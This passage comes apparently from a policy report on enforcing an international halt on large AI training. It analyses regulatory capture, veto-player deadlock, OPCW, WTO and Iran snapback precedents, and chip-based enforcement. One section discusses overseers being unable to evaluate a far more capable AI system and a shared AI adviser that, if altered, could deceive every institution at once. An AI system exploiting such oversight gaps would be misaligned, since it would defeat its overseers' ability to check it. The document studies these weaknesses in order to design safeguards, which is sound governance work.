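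Separation helps against bribery in their model because either monitor can expose the firm, so the firm has to silence both. If each monitor has an independent 10% chance of being silenced, the firm has a 1% chance of silencing both. The 27.1% above is higher because any of the three bodies at the cold store can end the case by doing nothing. A halt could gain the protection in their model by giving an audit office the power to reopen files that the inspectorate had closed, but the audit would have to come within the breakout time.

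Both models also need someone above the regulators who wants the public good and can reward honesty. Hiriart and colleagues assume that this designer always rewards regulators enough to keep them honest, and that separating the regulators only reduces the reward needed. A halt's inspectors might answer only to a council of governments, and one of those governments might be the one that has captured them.

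More officials can also mean more bribes. Hiriart and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard for the others, so the firm pays too much. A hospital that needed three approvals to train a harmless medical model could face three demands for bribes and might give up.

Lobbying is a legal and probably more common way to influence a regulator. Cihon and colleagues thought a central body might be cheaper to lobby, and cited undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example of capture. But they added that having many parallel institutions may favour powerful actors, who can afford to send people to every meeting.

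Which of the two effects applies depends on the captor's aim. If it costs $5 million a year to influence one body, a company that wants three bodies to act against a competitor must spend $15 million a year. A university laboratory could not afford that, but a large AI company easily could. Division therefore prices out poorer captors but not the companies and governments most able to misuse a halt. A company that only wants one body to act slowly still pays $5 million, and it can choose the weakest of the three.

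### Guards who rely on the other guards

In the capture model, each body's resistance is fixed, but guards, like overlapping monitors, may take less care when others are also on watch. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States rushed to add guards at its nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could leave the plants less secure. He gave three reasons. A new guard might be working for the terrorists and disable the whole force, which engineers would call a common-mode error. Guards might shirk because they expected colleagues to do the work. Managers who felt better protected might take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

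*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) tests how much the argument about shirking depends on Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each additional guard lowers that chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

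| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumptions, adding a third guard slightly reduces security, and adding a sixth makes the force useless. Under the mildest assumption about shirking, adding guards keeps improving security. Bunn thought such a collapse implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect it. But he found no public data on how security actually changes as guards are added. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show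 that such effects are possible, but not how strong they are at a real site.

If several institutions share the power to enforce a halt, shirking would probably occur between them as well as inside them. Judges may examine the inspectors' evidence less carefully if they know that the enforcement office will review it again, and the enforcement office may assume that the court has checked everything. Each body can be honest and still approve closing a site that nobody has examined properly. A captor who controls the inspectors would then get the other two bodies' approval without having to capture them.

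Rushed hiring could also weaken all three bodies. Bunn reported interview evidence that pressure to recruit guards after 2001 had led some US plants to cut training and background checks. Whoever had to staff three institutions at once to enforce a halt would be tempted to do the same.

Bunn also saw ways in which numbers help. A larger force can require two people to be present whenever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. This precaution is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and the guards of Russia's weapons use three people. A traitor who would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers may also hardly matter among 20. Bunn suggested settling the question with exercises in which mock attackers with non-lethal weapons test a real guard force. Those running a halt could do something similar by offering its inspectors fake bribes and sending its court forged evidence,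 to see how often one body caught what another had missed.

### Splitting the key

Cryptography offers a version of the two-person rule for machines. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder approved the message and that nobody has altered it since. In a threshold signature scheme, *n* people each hold a share of the secret key, and any *k* of them can produce a valid signature together, but fewer than *k* cannot. They never have to assemble the whole key, so a thief can't steal it from a single computer.

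If manufacturers built AI chips to obey only orders signed by *k* of *n* key holders, no official could switch off a data centre alone as long as *k* was at least 2. A captor would need to control *k* key holders to issue a false order, or *n* − *k* + 1 to block a genuine one. The table applies the earlier figures to three key holders, with and without the 5% shared cause.

| Signatures needed to stop a site | Capture to abuse, independent | Capture to permit, independent | Capture to abuse, shared cause | Capture to permit, shared cause |
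|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 5.0% |

Requiring two signatures out of three does better than a single authority against both kinds of captor. This works because the signers do the same job and can replace one another. An inspectorate, a court and an enforcement office can't replace one another as easily, since judges don't know how to search a building. But a treaty could let any two of them overrule the third at certain points. If the inspectorate ended its investigation of the cold store, for example, the court and the enforcement office could together send in another team.

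The effect of a split key also depends on what the chips do when no order arrives. If chips stop unless they receive a new signed licence every month, and each licence needs all three signatures, a captor who wants a forbidden project to continue has to control all three key holders, but one who wants a lawful site closed needs only one to refuse. The bottom row gives the probabilities for this case. Expiring licences suit people who worry most about a missed violation, but they would let a single key holder, whether corrupt or in honest disagreement with the others, threaten service to every hospital and bank that rented computing power from an affected data centre.

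Threshold signatures prove that enough key holders approved an order, but not that the order was justified or that the key holders were free to refuse. If one government appoints all of them, or one forged report convinces them all, the signature will still be valid. Threshold signatures also can't control a chip that was built or altered to ignore them.

### One adviser and one supply of chips

Nominally separate bodies can also share an adviser. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what would happen if governments gave a superintelligent system authority over a limited task, such as checking treaty compliance. People usually have several ways to control a powerful institution. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question and replace its leaders. One check can fail without the others failing because legislators, with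 help from staff economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

Rost argues that the checks would fail together if the system were far more capable than its overseers. The overseers couldn't assess its explanations, tell whether it had done well, or be sure that a penalty had worked. All three tasks require the ability to evaluate the system independently, and without that ability, having several checks adds little.

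A halt's inspectorate, court and enforcement office would have human staff, so Rost's argument applies to them only by extension. But all three might ask the same AI system to interpret chip records and satellite images, particularly if there were too much evidence for people to read. An error in that system, or a deliberate change by whoever maintained it, would affect all three at once. The judges could reject its advice only if they had some other way to check it.

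The problem would exist even with AI systems well below superintelligence. Rost expects checks to weaken together wherever AI systems improve faster than the tools for understanding them. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A halt should keep the second problem from getting worse, because nobody could lawfully build more capable systems. Using a different AI system in each body would help with hidden reasoning, provided the systems had different makers and didn't learn the same mistakes from the same data.

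Rival governments may still prefer a common adviser. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could test each side's models without revealing their secrets, although this would require favourable advances in the technology. Such a system would be very useful to two governments that refused to show each other anything, but it would also be an attractive target, since anyone who secretly altered it could deceive both of them.

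The same difficulty applies to hardware. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. In one of their methods, each chip reports its location through how quickly it responds to servers in known places. The chip proves its identity with a private key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If every inspectorate relied on these reports, a government that controlled the factory and kept copies of the keys could deceive them all.

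Scher and Thiergart also describe cheaper methods that don't depend on the chips, such as interviews, whistleblower programmes and inspectors who count the hardware. These are slower and more intrusive than the electronic methods. But they are worth keeping even if the electronic methods work well, because a government that had tampered with the chips would still have to keep its own employees quiet.

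### The removal of José Bustani

People have long controlled institutions through money and appointments, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a well-documented test case. Like the ISIA in MIRI's agency draft, the OPCW has a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, led the secretariat as director-general from its start in 1997. Members reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early, for a term that would have run until May 2005.

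By early 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reported that Washington blamed him for the OPCW's financial crisis and accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. It also objected that he had offered his inspectors to the UN for work in Iraq. Bustani gave a different explanation in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country, and that one member had earlier tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report.

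It is hard to say who was right about the finances. The OPCW could afford only 55% of the inspections it had planned for that year. Bustani said this was because the United States had imposed an inadequate budget. The US representative, Donald Mahley, largely blamed bad management, but conceded in his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002) that the difficulties were "not solely of the Director-General's making". Bustani said he had offered to submit to an independent inquiry and that his critics had refused.

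In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. According to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal, the US official John Bolton met Bustani on the eve of the Council's meeting and asked him to leave. When Bustani refused, Bolton reportedly said something like "Now we'll do it the other way". The motion failed. It won 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions, but needed two thirds of all 41 Council members.

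The United States then requested the Conference's first special session. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) records that 48 countries voted on 22 April to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The motion needed two thirds of the members "present and voting", which excluded abstentions, so it passed with 87% although only a third of the OPCW's 145 members had supported it. Under the Council's rule, which in effect counted an abstention as a vote against, it would have needed 97 votes.

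Concern about funding may have decided the vote. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its contribution if Bustani stayed. The Southeast Missourian (2002) reported that the organisation could have closed without US funds. Bustani told the delegates that only six million euros of that year's US contribution remained unpaid, and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" Nobody can tell how many delegates voted to protect the budget and how many voted against him because they thought he was a poor manager.

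Pressure of this kind can also work before any vote. According to Mahley, Bustani privately offered the United States on 5 April to replace his Australian deputy with an American of its choice. On the same day he wrote to every member's foreign minister that he would give large contributors no special treatment. The United States rejected the offer and publicised it as evidence against him. If the account is accurate, even a director-general who publicly defended his independence was willing to give up some of it to keep his job.

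Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. The OPCW argued that no tribunal could review his dismissal because it was a political decision. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. The judges held that a fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that members can't have "unfettered discretion" to end it early. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

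The Administrative Tribunal awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of the term, less any severance pay, and 50,000 euros for the injury. He hadn't asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had already held it for almost a year. The judges wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at the insistence of the United States, but they did not rule on Bustani's claim that the Conference had misused its authority under financial pressure. The ruling made an unfair dismissal more expensive for the OPCW's members as a group but did not penalize the government that had sought Bustani's removal.

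The record doesn't settle the members' motives, so it is unclear whether this was capture or a legitimate use of their power. The method would have worked for either purpose. Separate organs gave Bustani little protection because the Conference could dismiss him on its own, even after the Council had declined to ask for his resignation. Appointing him had required both organs, since the Council had to recommend a candidate before the Conference could vote. If dismissing him had also required both, he would probably have kept his post.

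The members of a halt could adopt that rule for the heads of its inspectorate and court. They could also pay their contributions several years in advance, or limit each country's share. A 5% limit would prevent any single government from closing an institution by withholding its money, but at least 20 countries would have to pay substantial amounts. Without such measures, one large contributor could threaten the inspectorate and the court at the same time.

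Strong protection against dismissal would also protect a chief inspector who had taken money from the cold store's owner. The members would need to act quickly against such an inspector, but the tribunal took a year to decide Bustani's case. The members could suspend the inspector on full pay until an independent panel had heard the evidence, but suspension would still give anyone trying to capture the inspectorate a change of leadership. After Bustani's dismissal, his deputy, John Gee, temporarily led the OPCW. Gee was an Australian whom Bustani had tried to remove, and Australia had voted for the dismissal.

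## Would separate institutions deadlock?

José Bustani might have kept his job if both OPCW organs had needed to agree to dismiss him. But any body that must consent to an action can also block it. If too many rules like this protected a halt's inspectors and judges, the institutions enforcing it might be unable to act against the cold store.

### Who has to agree?

Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a policy change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the existing policy. Change therefore gets harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

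A hypothetical scale of responses to the cold store runs from 0 for doing nothing to 10 for a missile strike. A warning letter is 1, a demand for electricity records is 2, an inspection is 4 and a power cut is 6. The inspectorate prefers a 6, the court a 4 and the enforcing states a 1, and each judges other responses by their distance from the one it prefers. The servers are running, so the status quo is 0. Each body will therefore accept anything up to twice its preferred score, because that is no further from its preference than doing nothing is. The inspectorate would accept any response on the scale, the court anything up to 8, and the enforcing states anything up to 2. All three want to do something, but they can't agree on anything stronger than a demand for records.

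Abolishing the court would not change the outcome, because the enforcing states would still refuse anything above 2. Tsebelis calls a player in the court's position "absorbed", because its preferences lie between those of the other veto players. The number of institutions is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the risk of deadlock. Three institutions run by officials of one government may amount to a single veto player, while one agency that needs the consent of both the United States and China has two.

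The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the inspectorate can offer the others a choice between a demand for records and nothing, it will get the records. If the enforcing states make the offer, they will propose a warning letter, and the other two will accept it because it is better than nothing.

A council that decides by majority counts as one collective veto player, since no single member can block it. Tsebelis's example is the Council of Ministers, where European governments vote on common laws. They had usually required unanimity until 1987, when they began to use qualified majorities. Within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The governments had also just committed themselves to a single market, so the voting rule was not the only cause.

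Absences can make a majority rule much stricter. If the five permanent members of the Executive Council in MIRI's agency draft stayed away, an inspection would need the votes of eight of the other ten members, or 80% of those present.

The evidence doesn't fit the theory neatly. David Mayhew found in 1991 that the United States passed about as many important laws when the two parties shared control of the government as when one party controlled all of it. Tsebelis replied that ending a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote in the Senate, takes 60 of the 100 votes, so important laws needed support from both parties anyway. This is plausible, but a defender of the theory can easily explain a failed prediction this way, by finding another veto player. For a fair test, researchers have to count the veto players before they look at the result.

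Disagreement among politicians can at least protect a court. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that judges are more independent where policy is hard to change, because politicians who can't agree with one another can't easily overrule a judge. They may also fail to replace a judge who retires.

### Deadlock preserves the default

Tsebelis considers resistance to change neither good nor bad in itself, because people who like the status quo are glad that nobody can alter it. Whoever designs a halt can choose that status quo.

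If the same three bodies keep the same preferences, but the building is a declared data centre whose chips switch off when its licence expires, the status quo becomes a power cut, or 6 on the scale. The inspectorate prefers that outcome to any other, so it refuses every alternative. The enforcing states can't turn the power back on without the inspectorate, so the servers stay off.

Deadlock between institutions keeps a halt in place if training needs a licence, but ends it if training can run until someone stops it. A treaty can require a licence for training at every declared data centre. But whatever the treaty's terms, deadlock would let a hidden site keep training, because its owner never applied for a licence and someone has to intervene to stop it.

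Deadlock over the limits themselves could loosen the halt, because a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If the ban on research failed to slow this trend and a deadlocked council left the limit at 10²⁴ operations for two years, a training run at the limit would then produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start.

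The halt also needs a default for when members disagree about whether to continue it. If it lapses unless they renew it every five years, any government with a veto can end it. If it lasts until they all agree to lift it, any of them can prolong it after the danger has passed, and sick people might go without treatments that better AI could have found. The inspectors' mandate, the budget and the judges' terms also expire, so a deadlock over renewing them can leave even a permanent treaty without people to enforce it.

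### How long can a decision take?

If *N* chips with a rated speed of *r* operations per second run at a fraction *u* of that speed, the time they need to complete *C* operations is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*).

MIRI's coalition draft lists an H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 would take about three days.

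| H100 chips | Time to train a new model to the 10²⁴ limit | Time to train an existing model further, to the 10²³ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 3½ hours |

The agency draft gives an accused government five days to answer a complaint and 24 hours to admit inspectors, so inspectors could take six days to arrive even if the Council voted instantly. On that schedule, they would arrive 23 days before a run on 1,000 chips reached the limit, but three days after a run on 10,000 chips did.

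A government that skipped the complaint and asked for an inspection at once would save five days. With 10,000 chips, that would leave just under two days for the Council to vote, the inspectors to find the servers and the host to switch them off. With the cold store's 20,000 chips, it would leave 11 hours. Both figures also depend on somebody noticing the training run the moment it starts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements, gives governments ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI's coalition draft cuts this to five days, with a caveat that even five may be too long.

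Handing a case from one institution to another can add delay. If an inspectorate, a court and an enforcement office each have an independent 90% chance of deciding within a day, the chance that all three do so is 0.9³, or about 73%. A single authority would be faster mainly if its staff could work on several steps at once, for example by sending engineers to the site while the judges were still reading the file. Separate institutions could do this too, but would have to arrange it beforehand.

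Crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The institute would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so it uses computation as "an available proxy". If a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 chips would take almost ten months to train it, and even a slow council might stop the training in time. If better algorithms had cut the requirement to 10²³, the same chips would need seven hours, and probably no council could act that quickly.

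The deadlines should therefore be shorter than the breakout time, which nobody knows. A low limit helps because a violation triggers the alarm earlier. The decision also has to come before training finishes, because the owner can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere even after inspectors close the building.

### North Korea and Iran

Governments have often taken years to make similar decisions. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement, but it has to leave binding sanctions and the use of force to the UN Security Council.

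In 1992, the inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to visit two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from having nuclear weapons. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in breach and report it to the Security Council. China voted against. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained.

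The United States negotiated a freeze with North Korea in 1994, but the deal collapsed in 2002. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none with two abstentions, and the Council took no action that year. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme, unanimously, on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the Board's first report.

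A single authority would have faced most of the same obstacles. China would still have opposed sanctions on neighbouring North Korea. The United States also had reason to hesitate. When it considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994, it expected a war that could kill vast numbers of people in South Korea.

Separation did protect the finding, because China had only one of the Board's 35 votes and was outvoted. If a merged body had used the Security Council's rules, China could have vetoed the finding as well as the penalty, and other governments would have had no official finding to act on.

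Iran's case moved faster. The Board found Iran in breach on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Council the following February by 27 votes to 3, with five abstentions. The Council imposed sanctions unanimously on 23 December 2006. The two institutions avoided deadlock because the permanent members broadly agreed. But the 15 months between the Board's finding and the sanctions is about 15 times as long as 1,000 chips would need to reach the training limit. The sanctions were also slow to work. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium in 2006 and about 19,000 in 2013.

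### Syria's investigators

During the civil war in Syria, the OPCW could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. The Security Council filled this gap on 7 August 2015 by unanimously creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW. By October 2016 the team had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas. On 28 February 2017, nine members of the Council voted for sanctions based on these findings, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

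On 4 April 2017, sarin gas killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The mandate of the team investigating the attack was due to expire in November. In the UN Security Council, Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government, and vetoed two more on 16 and 17 November. The first two proposals won 11 votes each, and the third, for only 30 more days, won 12. Bolivia was the only other country to vote against any of them. The investigation then closed.

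The OPCW's members rebuilt it inside their own organisation, where Russia has no veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, more than the required two thirds, to let the OPCW's staff identify perpetrators. The new team published its first findings in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

Russia would have protected its ally Syria in any body where it had a veto, so dividing the functions did not cause the failure to impose sanctions. The loss of the investigators would have been easier to avoid. The Security Council had set them up under a mandate that expired unless it was renewed, so a deadlock over enforcement could also stop monitoring. The OPCW could replace them because it had its own members and voting rules, but its new team did not issue a first report until almost 29 months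 after the original investigation closed.

Deadlock did not prevent the use of force, either. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack, more than six months before the investigators announced who was responsible. In April 2018, when no such team existed, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after an attack in Douma. The OPCW team did not blame the Syrian air force for that attack until January 2023. Syria and Russia rejected the findings in both cases, but the findings supported the governments that had already acted.

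Tsebelis expects judges or officials to start making policy when a political system can't. In Syria, foreign air forces acted instead. The same could happen under MIRI's drafts, which let a state use force before any ruling, and that state might attack the wrong building.

### A court without judges

When the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, its members gave up the right to block rulings against themselves. A panel of experts hears each dispute first, and its report takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. In return, the loser can appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body. But members must appoint its judges by consensus, so each member kept a veto over who would hear appeals.

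The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. It complained that the body exceeded its authority, treated its own past decisions as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal, which requires three.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges. The ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending, and nobody can hear it. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

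Separation contributed more to the deadlock in this case than in the other two. If the panels had had the final word, the United States could not have blocked their rulings by leaving a second court without judges. The United States also acted against the wishes of most members, 130 of whom eventually backed a proposal to fill the vacancies. A majority vote could have kept the Appellate Body open, although the United States might then have ignored its decisions.

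The WTO's founders foresaw a similar problem with the panels. If the two sides can't agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either can ask the director-general to choose. The Appellate Body had no such fallback. A halt court could copy the rule for panels, though an official who picked the judges would be a tempting target for capture.

On 30 April 2020, 19 members, including China and the European Union, notified the WTO of an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in their disputes with one another. More governments joined later, but the United States did not. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over frozen French fries.

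A replacement court that governments choose to join works reasonably well for trade, because two members can settle their dispute whatever others do. It would help less with a halt, because the government that disables the original court is the least likely to join its replacement, and a dangerous project in that country would threaten everyone who had joined.

### Emergency orders

Better rules can allow something to happen when the decision-makers can't agree. They also make it easier to act against an innocent party.

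An emergency order lets one official act alone for a limited time. Suppose the chief inspector under a halt could cut the power to a suspected site for ten days, long enough for the six-day complaint procedure and a vote. But training software regularly saves its progress, so a run interrupted on day 20 can resume from about the same point. If the court reaches no decision and nobody removes the saved model, the order only delays the end of the 1,000-chip run from day 29 to day 39.

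The harm to innocent owners depends on the evidence and on how long the order lasts. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, two of three monitors flagged 32 violators and about 70 innocent sites. Cutting the power to all of them for ten days would wrongly shut down the innocent sites for a combined total of about 700 days. If the orders lasted until the court lifted them, and disagreement delayed this for six months, the total would be about 12,600 days.

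A fixed expiry date therefore limits the harm to the innocent, but it also lets a violator restart if the court is deadlocked. The chief inspector could evade the limit by issuing a new order every ten days. A treaty could require new evidence for each new order.

### Approval by silence

Under approval by silence, a proposal passes unless enough people object in time. The agency draft uses this rule to let developers start a medium-sized training run if they hear nothing for 30 days. This makes a missed violation more likely if the reviewers are overworked or cannot agree. Neither of MIRI's drafts uses approval by silence to send in inspectors.

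The institute modelled its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and a suspected country's allies can't protect it by missing the vote.

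The convention's rule would remove the deadlock over inspecting the cold store. It would also let a government demand an inspection of a rival's lawful data centre to try to learn how it works. Using inspectors from neutral countries and charging for groundless requests would limit the harm. Silence would be a much worse basis for a military strike, which nobody can reverse.

Removing the veto doesn't guarantee that governments will use the procedure. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. Members may have feared that a country they accused would request an inspection of them in return.

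### The reversed veto

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Its Western negotiating partners worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the deal made the return of the old ones the default. Mishra (2025) describes this "snapback" in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

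Continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes and no veto (RFE/RL, 2025). Britain or France could therefore accuse Iran and then veto the resolution needed to keep the relief in place. Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, because their return did not require a vote.

The snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran depended on agreement about who could start it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and the Council took no action.

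Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a vote on a six-month delay backed by Russia and China had the same result (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). According to a United Nations transcript, Britain's representative said that the process was complete on 28 September and that six earlier resolutions were back in force.

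Nine votes are also enough to pass an ordinary resolution, so the nine governments that opposed further relief could have won a vote on new sanctions. But Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed those sanctions, which means the reversed veto probably changed the outcome.

Russia and China rejected it, arguing that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback. Russia also accused them of skipping the deal's procedure for settling disputes. It said the resolution behind the deal had expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council had no basis for discussing the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

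The old sanctions came with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the committee works by consensus, and it must approve the experts. By June 2026 the committee had not met once, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Opposition from China and Russia had apparently blocked the appointment of eight proposed experts and an update to the sanctions list.

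Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month, tried to pass the committee's report by silence, meaning it would go through unless someone objected, and the same two governments objected. The committee had let through 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets because nobody objected to them. A proposal can pass this way when no government cares enough to object, but not against a determined opponent if one objection is enough to block it.

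Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. They lost one such vote in March 2026 by 11 to 2, with two abstentions. But they could veto an extension of the expert panel's mandate, and did so on 17 September, although 11 members supported it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The panel had gone a full year without any experts.

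Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter critical of both vetoes, points out that the panel had documented sanctions violations by Russia itself. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran but not the people who were supposed to check compliance. The WTO had the same weakness because it made rulings automatic but let members veto appointments. To avoid this, a halt agreement would need defaults for its staff as well as its rules. Judges could stay until their successors took office, last year's budget could continue until members agreed on a new one, and the inspectors' mandate could last until a large majority ended it. However, these defaults would also make it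 harder for members to remove an inspectorate that kept accusing innocent people.

The main danger of snapback is that an unproven accusation can restore sanctions. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that a participant only had to give notice of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". France did cite evidence, including stocks of enriched uranium far above the agreed limit, but the procedure would have worked the same way without it. A mistake would also be hard to correct, because lifting the restored sanctions requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

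Suppose five governments could each trigger snapback, restoring penalties against the cold store's host, and each has an independent 5% chance of making a false accusation in a given year. The chance of at least one false accusation is about 23%. Requiring two governments to accuse the host together reduces this to about 2%. If each had a 60% chance of detecting a real violation, the same requirement would lower the chance of a valid accusation from 99% to 91%. That looks worthwhile, unless the governments are allies who rely on the same intelligence. The restored penalties could also lapse after a few months unless an independent court confirmed the violation.

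Snapback might suit a later stage of a halt, when governments wanted to relax a limit but still be able to reimpose it. If a tenfold increase in permitted training turned out to be dangerous, two members could restore the old limit without anyone else's consent, but they could not remove the models developers had trained in the meantime.

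## Can one body fairly judge the cases it brings?

A single agency could avoid many of these vetoes by employing the inspectors, judges and enforcement staff itself. But the owner of the cold store would then face judges who worked for the accuser. Internal separation, which gives each job to different people in the same organisation, is meant to limit that problem.

*Separation of Functions*, an article on two American labour agencies, lists good reasons to keep the jobs together: concentrated expertise, clearer accountability, efficiency and coordinated policy. Expertise could matter most during a halt, because few people can tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one.

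### Why an accuser might confirm the accusation

Suppose the head of a halt agency approves the case against the cold store and then hears the owner's defence. Acquitting the owner would mean admitting a mistake and embarrassing inspectors whose help the head will soon need. *Administrative Litigation at the FTC* (Ohlhausen, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote in 1969 that it was "too much to expect men of ordinary character and competence" to judge such cases impartially. However, an agency head who expects an outside court to review the decision has a reason to be strict about weak cases.

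Judges who had no part in the accusation may still feel pressure, because they share the agency's mission, budget and superiors. Lillian McEwen was an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, from 1995 to 2007. She told the Wall Street Journal that a colleague had "questioned my loyalty to the SEC" because she ruled for defendants too often, and that she retired as a result (*Former SEC ALJ Claims Bias*, 2015). This is one person's account, and the SEC's inspector general later found no evidence of bias among the judges (Carton, 2016).

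A halt agency could also hide bias behind a low standard of proof. For example, a 1% chance of a violation might justify a short power cut. A biased judge might treat evidence that supports a 6% chance as if it supported 60%, which could justify much harsher measures. Judges should therefore state separately how likely they think a violation is and how much certainty the measure requires.

### American rules on combined powers

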